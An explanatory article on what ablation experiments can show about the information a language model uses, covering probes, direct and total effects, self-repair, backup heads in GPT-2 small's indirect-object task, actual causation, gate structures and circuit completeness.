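# Redundancy, backup circuits and self-repair: what ablation can show about the information a language model uses

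## Ablation, and the difference between information present and information used

In an ablation experiment, a researcher switches off or overwrites one part of a trained neural network while it runs and measures how the output changes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that ablation resembles standard methods in neuroscience, and that earlier researchers had proposed it as a gold standard of evidence in research on how networks work. Researchers often use it to find out whether a language model uses a particular piece of information.

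A language model takes a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and scores every token that could come next. As it does this, its internal activity may carry information such as the tense of a verb, a person's birth year or whether a statement is true. Researchers have become good at detecting such information, but the output need not depend on all of it, and detection alone cannot show which parts the model uses.

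### How a transformer produces its output

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of them on which later ablation studies build. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that exists separately at each token position. The layers then come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron). Every layer computes its output from the current stream and adds that output back in:

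stream after the pair = stream before + attention output + MLP output

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head attends to the current token and every earlier one, meaning that it gives each a weight. It then copies information from the stream at the heavily weighted positions, transforms it and adds the result at the current position. Only attention heads move information between positions. An MLP layer transforms the contents of each position separately, using many small units called neurons. A "component" is anything that adds its output to the stream, whether a head, a whole layer or a single neuron.

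After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the stream to a standard size, and the unembedding matrix turns the result into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. Raising one token's logit by 1 relative to another's multiplies the odds of the first token over the second by about 2.7.

Because the stream is a sum, each logit is nearly a sum too. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) shows that, with the rescaling factor held fixed, a token's logit splits into one contribution from each component, plus a constant. Elhage and colleagues observe that what a layer adds to the stream remains there unless a later layer deletes it. The late stream can therefore hold a lot of information that no remaining layer will use.

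### Finding information with a probe

To learn whether a model's internal activity carries some fact, researchers train a probe. They run the model on many texts for which they know the fact, record the activity at one layer, and fit a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the fact from the recorded numbers. If the probe predicts well on new texts, the information is present in a form that a simple formula can extract. According to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), some researchers have also taken the success of a linear probe to reveal features that the original model uses.

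A probe can recover information from a model's activity even if the model doesn't use that information, because the probe and the model's later layers may compute from different parts of the same activity. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that an activity vector can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses about what information a model uses, and advise against treating probe results as evidence of use.

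The clearest demonstration that a model can encode information its task doesn't require comes from sentence encoders that predate the transformer. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. A probe for tense still reached 82.8% accuracy on one of these encoders, against 82.9% for the same design trained on an equally large ordinary sample and 50% for guessing. Much of the information seems to have come from the initial word vectors. When training started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for that design fell to about 61%, which is still above chance.

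Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found a similar gap in eight modern language models, so the gap is not limited to a small encoder with a deliberately useless feature. They asked 80 causal questions in which the prompt contradicts common sense, for example by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, a probe recovered the answer that the prompt supports at least 96.9% of the time, but the model's own Yes or No was right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. The information still affected the predictions of a seven-billion-parameter model. When Ding and Zhang removed the corresponding direction from its activity, the difference between its predictions for a question and for the same question with cause and effect swapped shrank by 96%. Yet altering the value along that direction did not reliably change the stated answer. A model may therefore use information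 for one output and not for another, so a claim that it uses information should specify the output.

A probe can also miss the part of the activity that matters even when there is such a part to find. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied the birth years of 8,000 people in Llama-2-7B, a model whose stream has 4,096 dimensions. They compared an ordinary least-squares probe with a ridge probe, which adds a penalty λ on large weights. If one describes the activity along its principal directions, the weight that the probe gives to each direction is

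weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. With λ at zero, a direction along which the activity hardly varies has a tiny denominator, and a small accidental covariance then earns it an enormous weight.

The unpenalised probe had the lowest prediction error (0.07, against 0.25 for the ridge probe). Emneby and colleagues then tested whether the model used the direction each probe had found. They took the model's activity for one person, replaced its value along that direction with the value from a person born in another decade, and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved accordingly. The error after the replacement was 13.7 for the unpenalised probe, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 for the ridge probe. Overfitting probably explains part of the unpenalised probe's lead in prediction, since they scored each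 probe on the same people they had fitted it to. But the same failure appeared in a toy transformer for which they had enumerated every possible input of up to eight tokens, so sampling noise can't explain it there.

A model can also use information that probes barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activity at the objects' positions changed the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but swapping the activity had no effect on the prediction.

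### Ablation as the next test

To test whether the output depends on something, researchers can change that thing and look at the output. In an ablation, they run the model on a text, replace the output of a chosen component with another value, and let the remaining layers compute as usual from the altered stream. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average output over some set of texts, and resample ablation with its output on a different text. The choice of replacement affects the result, sometimes a great deal.

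In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used ablation to check what a truthfulness probe had found in Gemma-2-9B when the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the model's activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activity vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

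Then they subtracted sets of features from the stream. Removing features that were on both lists reversed the model's answer in 13% to 27% of cases, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe favoured reversed it in 6% of cases, and removing random features in 1%. The probe's own reading shifted about five times as much when they removed the probe-only features as when they removed the shared ones. Most of what the probe weighted heavily therefore had only a small influence on the answer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) raises a further problem with removal, arguing that ablating a single probe direction does not remove what the probe read.

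### Direct effect and total effect

A component can influence the output directly, by adding to the right answer's logit, or indirectly, by supplying information that later components use to compute their own contributions. McGrath and colleagues use two definitions from causal inference to distinguish these effects.

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which is the change in the output when the component's value changes and everything downstream can change in response. The direct effect is the change in the output when the component's value changes and every other component keeps its value from the normal run. Measuring it in a transformer doesn't require a separate experiment. One multiplies the component's output by the unembedding matrix, with the rescaling factor fixed at its normal value, and reads off the contribution to the token of interest. Researchers commonly call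 this contribution the component's direct effect, with a positive sign when it helps.

Rushing and Nanda give a worked example. Consider an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct next token, and suppose that this logit stands at 12.0 in the intact model. A researcher now resample-ablates the head. The replacement comes from an unrelated text and adds roughly nothing to this particular token, so the head's own contribution falls from 0.5 to about zero. If nothing else changed, the logit would drop to 11.5. In fact it drops only to 11.8. The total effect is a loss of 0.2, and the discrepancy is

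−0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Something downstream must have made up this 0.3, since the logit is the sum of its contributions. Rushing and Nanda call this quantity self-repair. The subtraction gives its size but not its source. Other heads may have contributed more, components that had been lowering the logit may have lowered it less, or the final normalisation may have rescaled the remaining contributions.

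Ablation removes a component's own contribution and may also disrupt later components that depended on it, so one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. For many components it is. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because their output matters mainly as input to later layers. Ablation results are hard to interpret in the reverse case, when the total effect is smaller than the direct effect.

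### The indirect object identification task

The standard example in this literature comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

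Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one (here, Mary minus John). A change that raises both logits equally leaves this measure the same. The mean difference across 100,000 examples was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the repeated one. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

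To find the heads that directly affect the answer, they replaced each head's output with its output on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the change reach the logits along every route except through other attention heads. This measures slightly more than the strict direct effect, since the change could still pass through MLP layers. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out as raising the logit difference, while 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it. The first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero.

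The three helpful heads are the name mover heads. At the end of the sentence, they place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To check that the heads copy what they attend to, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would add to the logits if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

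Four other heads, in layers 7 and 8, influence the answer mostly through the name movers. They reduce the name movers' attention to John, which leaves more of it for Mary.

### Full access to the model

Experiments on language models are easier than those in most sciences, because a researcher who has the weights can record every number the model computes, change any of them, and rerun the model as often as needed. McGrath and colleagues describe this as almost the opposite of ordinary causal analysis, since "we know the causal model with complete certainty", down to individual parameters. Emneby and colleagues draw a similar contrast with neuroimaging, where researchers also fit decoders to recorded activity but cannot test the decoder's weights by intervening.

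Even with such access, the results have to be interpreted. The parameters have no obvious meaning, as McGrath and colleagues go on to say, and neither does a change in a logit. For example, the name movers' attention, copying and direct effects all indicate that these heads put Mary's name into the output, yet task performance barely suffered when Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. One could take this to mean that GPT-2 small does not use the name movers, or that it uses them but has another way to produce the name once they are gone. Each reading assumes something about how the rest of the model behaves after the ablation, and the drop in the logit difference cannot show whether that assumption is correct.

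## The argument from an ablation result to a claim of use

If ablating a component barely changes the output, researchers may conclude that the model does not use the component, or the information it carries, for the task. If the output gets worse, they may conclude that the model does use it. Both conclusions go beyond the measurement, which gives only the ablation's total effect on the output.

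### From little change to "not used"

Suppose a researcher ablates one head of GPT-2 small during the IOI task and the logit difference hardly moves. To conclude that the model does not use this head to produce the right name, the researcher has to assume four things:

1. No duplicate: no other component was doing the same job in the intact model.
2. No reaction: the rest of the model went on computing as before.
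3. Clean removal: the replacement took the information out and added nothing.
4. A sensitive test: the inputs and the metric would have shown a loss.

Redundancy breaks the assumption that the ablated component has no duplicate. If two heads both write "Mary" into the residual stream and either is enough, ablating one can leave the output unchanged without any other component changing its behaviour.

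Self-repair violates the assumption that the rest of the model does not react to the ablation. For instance, a backup head may contribute more once another head is removed, making up for part of the loss. The measured model then differs from the intact one in more than the missing head.

Clean removal can fail because the replacement still carries the information. If a name mover's new value comes from another sentence in which Mary is also the right answer, the head will keep promoting "Mary". A replacement can also happen to raise the right answer's logit in some other way, which offsets a real loss.

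The test may also be too coarse. An ablation that lowered the logit difference by 1 on every IOI sentence would probably leave most answers correct, since the usual margin is much larger, and a researcher who recorded only accuracy would see almost no change. Averages over a large body of text can also hide a loss. Rushing and Nanda observed that heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so they also measured self-repair on just the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest.

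### From damage to "used"

When an ablation does damage, the researcher no longer has to worry about duplicates or the sensitivity of the test, but the other two assumptions still matter. The replacement may have done the harm itself, for example by feeding later layers activity unlike what they normally receive. Later components may also have performed worse in response, which Rushing and Nanda call "downstream breakage" when the ablated head was a helpful one. Breakage is good evidence of use if those components needed the information, but it may only reflect a disturbance, and the size of the total effect does not distinguish the two.

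Claiming that the model uses a component for a particular task also requires assuming that the lost activity carried something specific to that task. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, describes a case where this assumption seems false. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 neurons with large effects and set them to zero, which cut the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect, so the result passed the usual control.

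Yavuz then gave the same 12 neurons their values from other capital questions, and the margin stayed the same. The neurons' activity was nearly constant across questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical magnitude of 2.53. The model's answer depended on this steady signal, but there is no evidence that the signal contained anything about Paris or Stockholm. The zero ablation therefore supports the claim that the neurons are necessary for the task, but not that the model uses them to identify the capital.

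Damage also doesn't show whether the answer depended just as much on other components. In a second experiment, Yavuz gave three slightly larger models questions that combine two facts, such as which country the Eiffel Tower is in and what that country's capital is. Overwriting 12 neurons with their values from the question about the first fact made the models prefer the intermediate answer (France) to the final one (Paris) in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, Yavuz found two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 neurons, and overwriting either subset alone was enough to switch the preference. A researcher who had tested only one subset would have had no reason to suspect that the other had the same effect.

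### Three senses of "used"

Part of the difficulty is that "the model uses this component" can mean at least three things:

- The component contributed: in the intact run, its output was part of the computation that produced the answer.
- The output depended on it: without the component, and with the rest of the model free to respond, the output would have been different.
- The model could have fallen back on it: had some other component failed, this one would have supplied what was missing.

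A total effect measures dependence, relative to the chosen replacement value. It gives only indirect evidence about contribution, and ablating a single component in an otherwise intact model gives almost no evidence about fallback. The table shows what happens when a researcher ablates each of five kinds of idealised component alone.

| Component | Contributed | Output depended on it | Could replace another | Change when ablated alone |
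|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only source of the information | yes | yes | no | large |
| One of two full duplicates | yes | no | yes | none |
| Source with a complete backup | yes | no | no | none |
| The backup | no | no | yes | none |
| Component with no role | no | no | no | none |

Four of the five give the same result. If the removal was clean and the test sensitive, a result of "none" justifies concluding that the output did not depend on the component. Concluding that the component contributed nothing also requires the assumptions about duplicates and reactions.

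Real components usually fall between these rows. In Rushing and Nanda's worked example, a researcher could report either the head's direct effect or the smaller total effect as its importance. The two numbers measure different things, and the self-repair that accounts for the gap may or may not have come from something that should be called a fallback. Similarly, the name movers in GPT-2 small contributed to the right answer, but the answer depended on them much less than their direct effects suggest.

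### Two causes that each suffice

The reasoning behind ablation is what lawyers and philosophers call the but-for test: A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that most causal methods in interpretability take this idea for granted and therefore inherit its known failures.

Overdetermination occurs when an effect has several causes that would each have been enough to produce it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the example of a forest fire. An arsonist drops a lit match and lightning strikes a tree, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had happened, so by the but-for test neither caused the fire.

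Mueller describes the equivalent in a network. Suppose that two neurons both excite a third, whose activity levels off once it has enough input, for instance

B = min(1, A₁ + A₂)

with A₁ and A₂ both equal to 1. Ablating either neuron leaves B at 1, and a search that ablates one neuron at a time will report that neither matters. The third neuron is acting as an OR gate.

Halpern's definition of actual causation, meaning the causation of a particular event, was written to handle such cases. Let X be one variable or several. The actual value of X is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

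1. X did have that value, and the outcome did occur.
2. For some other value of X, and some set of other variables W, changing X while holding W at its actual values prevents the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

The set W may be empty, so anything that passes the but-for test still counts as a cause. In the fire example, the match still fails the test when the lightning is held at its actual value, because the lightning burns the forest without the match. Only changing both prevents the fire, so the match and the lightning are jointly a cause, and Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause". The equivalent change in the network is to ablate both neurons.

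Earlier versions of the definition, by Halpern and Judea Pearl, allowed the other variables to take values they did not actually have. If we suppose there was no lightning, the match makes a difference, and vice versa, so each counts as a cause by itself. The equivalent experiment in a language model is to ablate one neuron first and then measure the effect of ablating the other. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies the same idea to backups, treating a component's causal importance as conditional on which others remain available.

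Measuring direct effects does not solve the problem of the two neurons. B stays at 1 whatever happens to A₁, as long as A₂ is held at its normal value of 1. The researcher has to change both, and usually doesn't know which two to choose. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of any size. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the philosophical argument that overdetermination is no obstacle in principle, since researchers can rerun a model on the same input as often as they like and test each candidate cause. Researchers can do this, but testing one candidate per run would still miss both neurons.

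It is less clear how often this happens. Mueller conceded in 2024 that no one had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. Mueller argues that the problem can still arise in networks, even though their effects are continuous rather than yes-or-no. Overlapping causes can have small individual effects, and researchers often use a threshold on effect size to decide which components to include in an explanation, which turns continuous effects back into a yes-or-no verdict. Mueller also argues that missing a few causes matters, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the omissions systematic.

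In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves that a similar mismatch can arise even when the effects simply add. The model's decision is the sign of a score to which several components contribute. Ablating a component removes its current contribution. Patching it with its value from another input changes the score by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs, and neither this difference nor the contribution removed by ablation limits the size of the other.

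Suppose the sign of a score determines a decision, and two components each contribute −1 to the score on one input and +3 on another, for totals of −2 and 6. Ablating one component on the first input changes the score to −1 but leaves the decision unchanged. Replacing its value with the one from the second input changes the score to 3 − 1 = 2 and flips the decision. Patching therefore shows that each component can determine the answer, while ablation makes each look dispensable, even though neither component reacts to a change in the other. Part of this error comes from an insensitive metric, because a researcher who recorded the score as well as the decision would have seen the change from −2 to −1.

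### A cause that forestalls a backup

The other standard problem is pre-emption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not. By the but-for test, there is again no cause, since the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw. Yet almost everyone would say that Suzy broke it and Billy didn't.

Halpern represents the story with separate variables for throwing and hitting. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's hasn't hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. Billy's rock did not actually hit, and the definition allows us to hold that fact fixed. The bottle then doesn't shatter if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because without it Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle, whatever else we hold at its actual value.

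Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as pre-emption. In the Hydra effect, a later attention layer contributes more after an earlier one is ablated. The component active in the intact model corresponds to Suzy and the backup to Billy. Mueller adds that a simple ablation would discover the active component and miss the backup, but this is true only if the backup compensates partially. If it compensates completely, as Billy's rock does, ablating the active component has no effect either. Self-repair in language models is usually incomplete, so some effect often remains, but it is smaller than the component's contribution.

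McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that has the effect in the intact network is responsible for the output in such cases, or the circuits that compensate after its removal. They suggest that actual causation may be a useful approach to this question. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) has since applied Halpern's definition of actual causation to neural networks, with inputs as the candidate causes.

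For internal components, measuring the direct effect already covers much of the test for actual causation. The measurement holds every other component at its normal value, which amounts to applying Halpern's second condition with W chosen to be all the other components. If a component has a nonzero direct effect on a logit, its activity is an actual cause of that logit's value. To count as a cause of the right name's winning, the component needs a direct effect large enough that removing it would make the name lose. Holding the backup at its normal, quiet value is equivalent to stipulating that Billy's rock doesn't hit.

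Two toy systems from McGrath and colleagues show how the argument from ablation to use works and where it fails. In both, a component x copies the input u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is a later component that can respond to x. Ablating x sets it to 0.

| Later component | Normal output | x ablated, f free to respond | x ablated, f held at its normal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair: f is 0 if x = u, and u otherwise | u | u | 0 |
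| Erasure: f = −x | 0 | 0 | −u |

In the self-repair system, ordinary ablation shows no change, but the direct effect recovers the contribution of x, as one would want. In the erasure system, x also has a large direct effect, but the later component always cancels it, so the output is zero regardless of x. Taken literally, Halpern's definition makes x a cause of this zero output.

Halpern discusses a case with the same structure, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival. Halpern accepts that this is arguably wrong and proposes excluding such cases by considering how normal the imagined situation is. The same concern applies to models, because freezing the rest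 of the network can create a combination of activity that the network would never produce. A direct effect is therefore evidence that a component contributed, but it leaves open whether the contribution survived to the output.

A direct effect of zero doesn't show that a component contributed nothing. The four heads in GPT-2 small that steer the name movers' attention act mainly through other heads, so freezing those other heads hides the four heads' influence. Halpern's definition instead allows a researcher to freeze only the suspected backups and let the name movers respond. But whether a component counts as a cause then depends on which variables the researcher distinguishes. If we drop the variables for hitting from the rock-throwing story, Suzy's and Billy's throws become symmetrical and each is only part of a cause. Treating a whole layer as one component may likewise give a different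 result from treating its heads separately.

Philosophers have not settled on this definition. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential accounts, and counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them. Halpern claims only to have shown that the definition is useful, not to have proved it correct. The definition also concerns single events, whereas a claim that a model uses a head for the IOI task covers many sentences. The head may be a cause of the right answer on some of them and not on others.

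### Lesions and recovery in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced these problems long before anyone ablated a language model. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes how researchers infer that a brain area supports a function when damage to the area impairs that function and spares another. Recovery complicates this inference. Monkeys that permanently lose either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, two areas that control eye movements, have only a temporary deficit, but losing both causes a lasting one.

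Researchers then began to compare permanent lesions with temporary inactivation. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied a brain region called Nif in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing Nif disrupted the birds' song. Destroying it did too, but the song recovered within one or two days. Bell and Bultitude explain that the loss of Nif had disturbed activity in a connected region that singing does require, and that the song returned when that activity recovered. The initial disruption therefore did not show that Nif itself produced the song.

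Recovery can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a circuit that is normally used look unnecessary. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) silenced the primary visual cortex of mice that had learned to detect faint patterns. Brief silencing severely impaired the mice, but when the area was silenced for whole sessions, performance largely recovered by the first full day. Brief silencing then impaired it again. They concluded that mice normally rely on this area, although other circuits can compensate. They call the area "instructive" because it supplies information for the task, whereas a "permissive" area only keeps other regions working. The nearly constant neurons that Yavuz found look more like the permissive kind.

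Language models compensate for lost activity differently from animals. An animal recovers over hours or days, as neural activity readjusts or the animal learns to use other circuits, so neuroscientists can limit the problem by testing soon after the inactivation. A language model's weights are frozen during ablation, so it learns nothing. Its later layers compensate within the same forward pass, the single run from input to output, because the weights already determine how they respond when a signal is missing. A researcher therefore can't measure the output before compensation begins, but can hold the later components at the values they had in the intact run, which is not possible for all the neurons of a living brain.

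## Several components doing the same job at once

Two components are redundant when both do the same job at the same time in the intact model. A backup component contributes little until another component is removed. A researcher can distinguish redundancy from backup by measuring what one component contributes before and after ablating the other.

The idea that attention heads duplicate one another is older than most research on circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a particular task. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig ranked heads by importance and pruned the low-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues cite that work when discussing GPT-2 small, where almost every job in the IOI task is done by several heads. They think training is unlikely to produce perfect duplicates, but that redundancy is more likely on a single narrow task.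 Two heads that behave differently on other text may be interchangeable on IOI sentences.

### OR, AND and additive gates

Complete redundancy has the structure of an OR gate. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a version that a neural network can easily compute:

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

Here x and y are each 0 or 1, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For these inputs, the formula gives the same result as the neuron in Mueller's example, whose activity levels off at 1.

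Suppose x and y are both 1. The ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, so the output is 1. If a researcher ablates x by setting it to 0, the ReLU receives 0 and still returns 0, so the output stays at 1. Ablating only y gives the same result. If the researcher ablates both, the ReLU receives and returns 1, and the output falls to 0.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, compare this gate with two others. An AND gate needs both inputs, while in what they call an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. With both inputs normally at 1, the gates behave as follows:

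| Gate | Formula | Normal output | One input ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | ReLU(x + y − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x + y) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The effects of the two single ablations add up to the effect of the joint ablation only in the ADDER gate. Judging by the single ablations, each input seems responsible for the whole output in the AND gate and for none of it in the OR gate.

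Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, turn this comparison into a measurement. They restore a component while various sets of the others are present, and record how much the model's loss (its error) falls each time. From these gains they calculate three quantities:

- Uniqueness is the smallest gain in any context.
- Redundancy is the gain when all the others are absent, minus the smallest gain.
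- Synergy is the largest gain, minus the gain when all the others are absent.

Let the loss be the shortfall from the normal output. Restoring one input of the OR gate reduces the loss by 1 if the other input is absent and by 0 if it is present, so the gate's redundancy is 1 and its synergy and uniqueness are 0. For the AND gate, the reduction is 0 if the other input is absent and 1 if it is present, so the synergy is 1. For the ADDER gate, the reduction is 1 in both cases, so the uniqueness is 1.

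The number of contexts doubles with each added component, which limits the method to small sets unless one samples. Aghilar and colleagues ran every combination for ten units in the IOI task. Head 9.6, one of the name movers, had negative uniqueness, meaning that adding it made the prediction worse when some sets of other heads were present. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks heads in larger models by synergy and redundancy, and reports that disturbing the most synergistic quarter did much more damage than disturbing the most redundant ones or a random selection. This would be expected if redundancy protects a model from the loss of single parts.

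### What automated searches find

Researchers have automated the search for circuits because testing connections by hand is slow. Conmy and colleagues tried three search methods on a one-layer toy transformer in which two attention heads each output 1 and the MLP computes the OR of their outputs. A correct search would return both heads.

The ACDC algorithm (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) works backwards from the output. At each connection it replaces the activity with a corrupted value, here zero, and permanently deletes the connection if the output changes by less than a threshold. On an OR gate with two heads as inputs, removing the first head's connection doesn't change the output, so ACDC deletes it. Removing the second then drops the output to 0, so ACDC keeps that connection. ACDC therefore finds only one of the two inputs, and the order of testing determines which.

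Subnetwork probing trains a mask over the components, with a reward for preserving the output and a penalty for each component it keeps. It also found only one of the OR inputs, along with several nodes that did not belong. Chen and colleagues explain that keeping a second OR input adds to the penalty without improving performance.

The third method, which Conmy and colleagues adapted from the importance score of Michel, Levy and Neubig, found neither head. It uses gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change in each component while the others remain active. With both inputs at 1, the ReLU receives −1, well inside its flat range, so the gradient for each input is zero.

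Conmy and colleagues say that there are many easy fixes, but that explaining real language models should take priority over solving the toy case. ACDC's result is arguably more misleading for a reader of the finished circuit, because the circuit reproduces the output perfectly and gives no sign that an equally active head is missing.

### Noising and denoising

All three searches began with a normal run and looked for changes that broke it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising when the replacement activations come from a second, corrupted prompt. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one component's activation with its value from "The Louvre is in". If the model stops answering "Rome", that component was necessary to maintain the answer. Zero and mean ablation also test what breaks the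 behaviour, but they use different replacement values.

Denoising goes in the opposite direction. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, inserts one component's value from the normal run, and checks whether the normal answer returns. This tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Suppose corruption sets both inputs to an OR gate to 0, so the output is 0. Restoring either input returns the output to 1, so denoising finds both inputs, while noising finds neither. In an AND gate, restoring one input leaves the output at 0 because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds neither input, while noising finds both. Both methods find the inputs to an ADDER gate.

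Denoising can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, so the neuron counts as sufficient. But its normal value already includes the results of earlier computation, including the head's, so the test doesn't show that the neuron could do the task without the head.

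Both methods also detect only what differs between the two prompts. A component that encodes that the sentence is about a landmark's location would have nearly the same value for the Colosseum and the Louvre, so swapping that value would change little, even if the model depends heavily on the component.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates too, since either the original head or its backup is enough. The comparison works for noising but seems to fail for denoising, which inserts a component's value from the normal run, where a backup contributes little. So denoising should find components that were already redundant but miss most backups.

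### Gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues used the difference between noising and denoising to look for gates in GPT-2 small. They searched for circuits with each method on three tasks: IOI, completing a span of years such as "from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and making a pronoun agree with its noun. They assigned connections found only by noising to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates.

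To check this classification on the IOI task, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in the model's output distribution. In the AND group, removing one connection changed the output about as much as removing two. In the OR group, removing one connection changed it little. In the ADDER group, removing two connections changed it much more than removing one. These results roughly match the patterns in the table of gates.

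The OR gates nearly always joined heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads, which attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, fed into one S-inhibition head through an OR gate. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. The three name movers connected to the output through an ADDER gate, so they share a function but are not full duplicates in the way that heads joined by an OR gate are.

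OR gates also make circuit searches less reproducible. If a search keeps one of two interchangeable inputs more or less arbitrarily, two researchers can get different circuits from the same model. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted how many connections differed between each pair. For IOI circuits of 5,000 connections, ACDC's circuits differed by about 127 more connections on average when it used noising alone than when it combined noising with denoising. For Edge Pruning, a method that learns a mask, the figure was about 510.

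The experiments don't establish how common OR gates are. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of all three types of connection, while Edge Pruning and a gradient-based method found far fewer OR connections. Connections can also be misclassified when the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, because some ADDER connections will then appear only in the noising circuit and look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues made the two circuits equal in size, which reduces this problem, but some labels may still be wrong.

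### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues had already proposed a way to check a circuit for missing duplicates. Suppose a model contains two identical, separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR gate. If a researcher finds only C₁ and knocks out everything else, the model still performs the task perfectly. C₁ is then faithful, meaning it performs as well as the whole model, but it leaves out half of what the model uses.

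Let F be the average logit difference when a given set of components is working. Wang and colleagues call a circuit C complete if, for every subset K of C, removing K from the circuit and from the whole model gives similar results. The incompleteness score for K is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If K is all of C₁, nothing remains of the circuit and it fails at the task, but the model still has C₂ and succeeds. The score is therefore large, and the researcher learns that C₁ is missing something.

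A second criterion, minimality, guards against including irrelevant components. A simple ablation would wrongly reject every part of C₁ and C₂, because each circuit covers for the other. Minimality instead requires that for each component v there is some set K whose prior removal makes v matter. The minimality score is

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

For a component of C₁, one chooses K to be all of C₂. Removing v then destroys the only remaining circuit.

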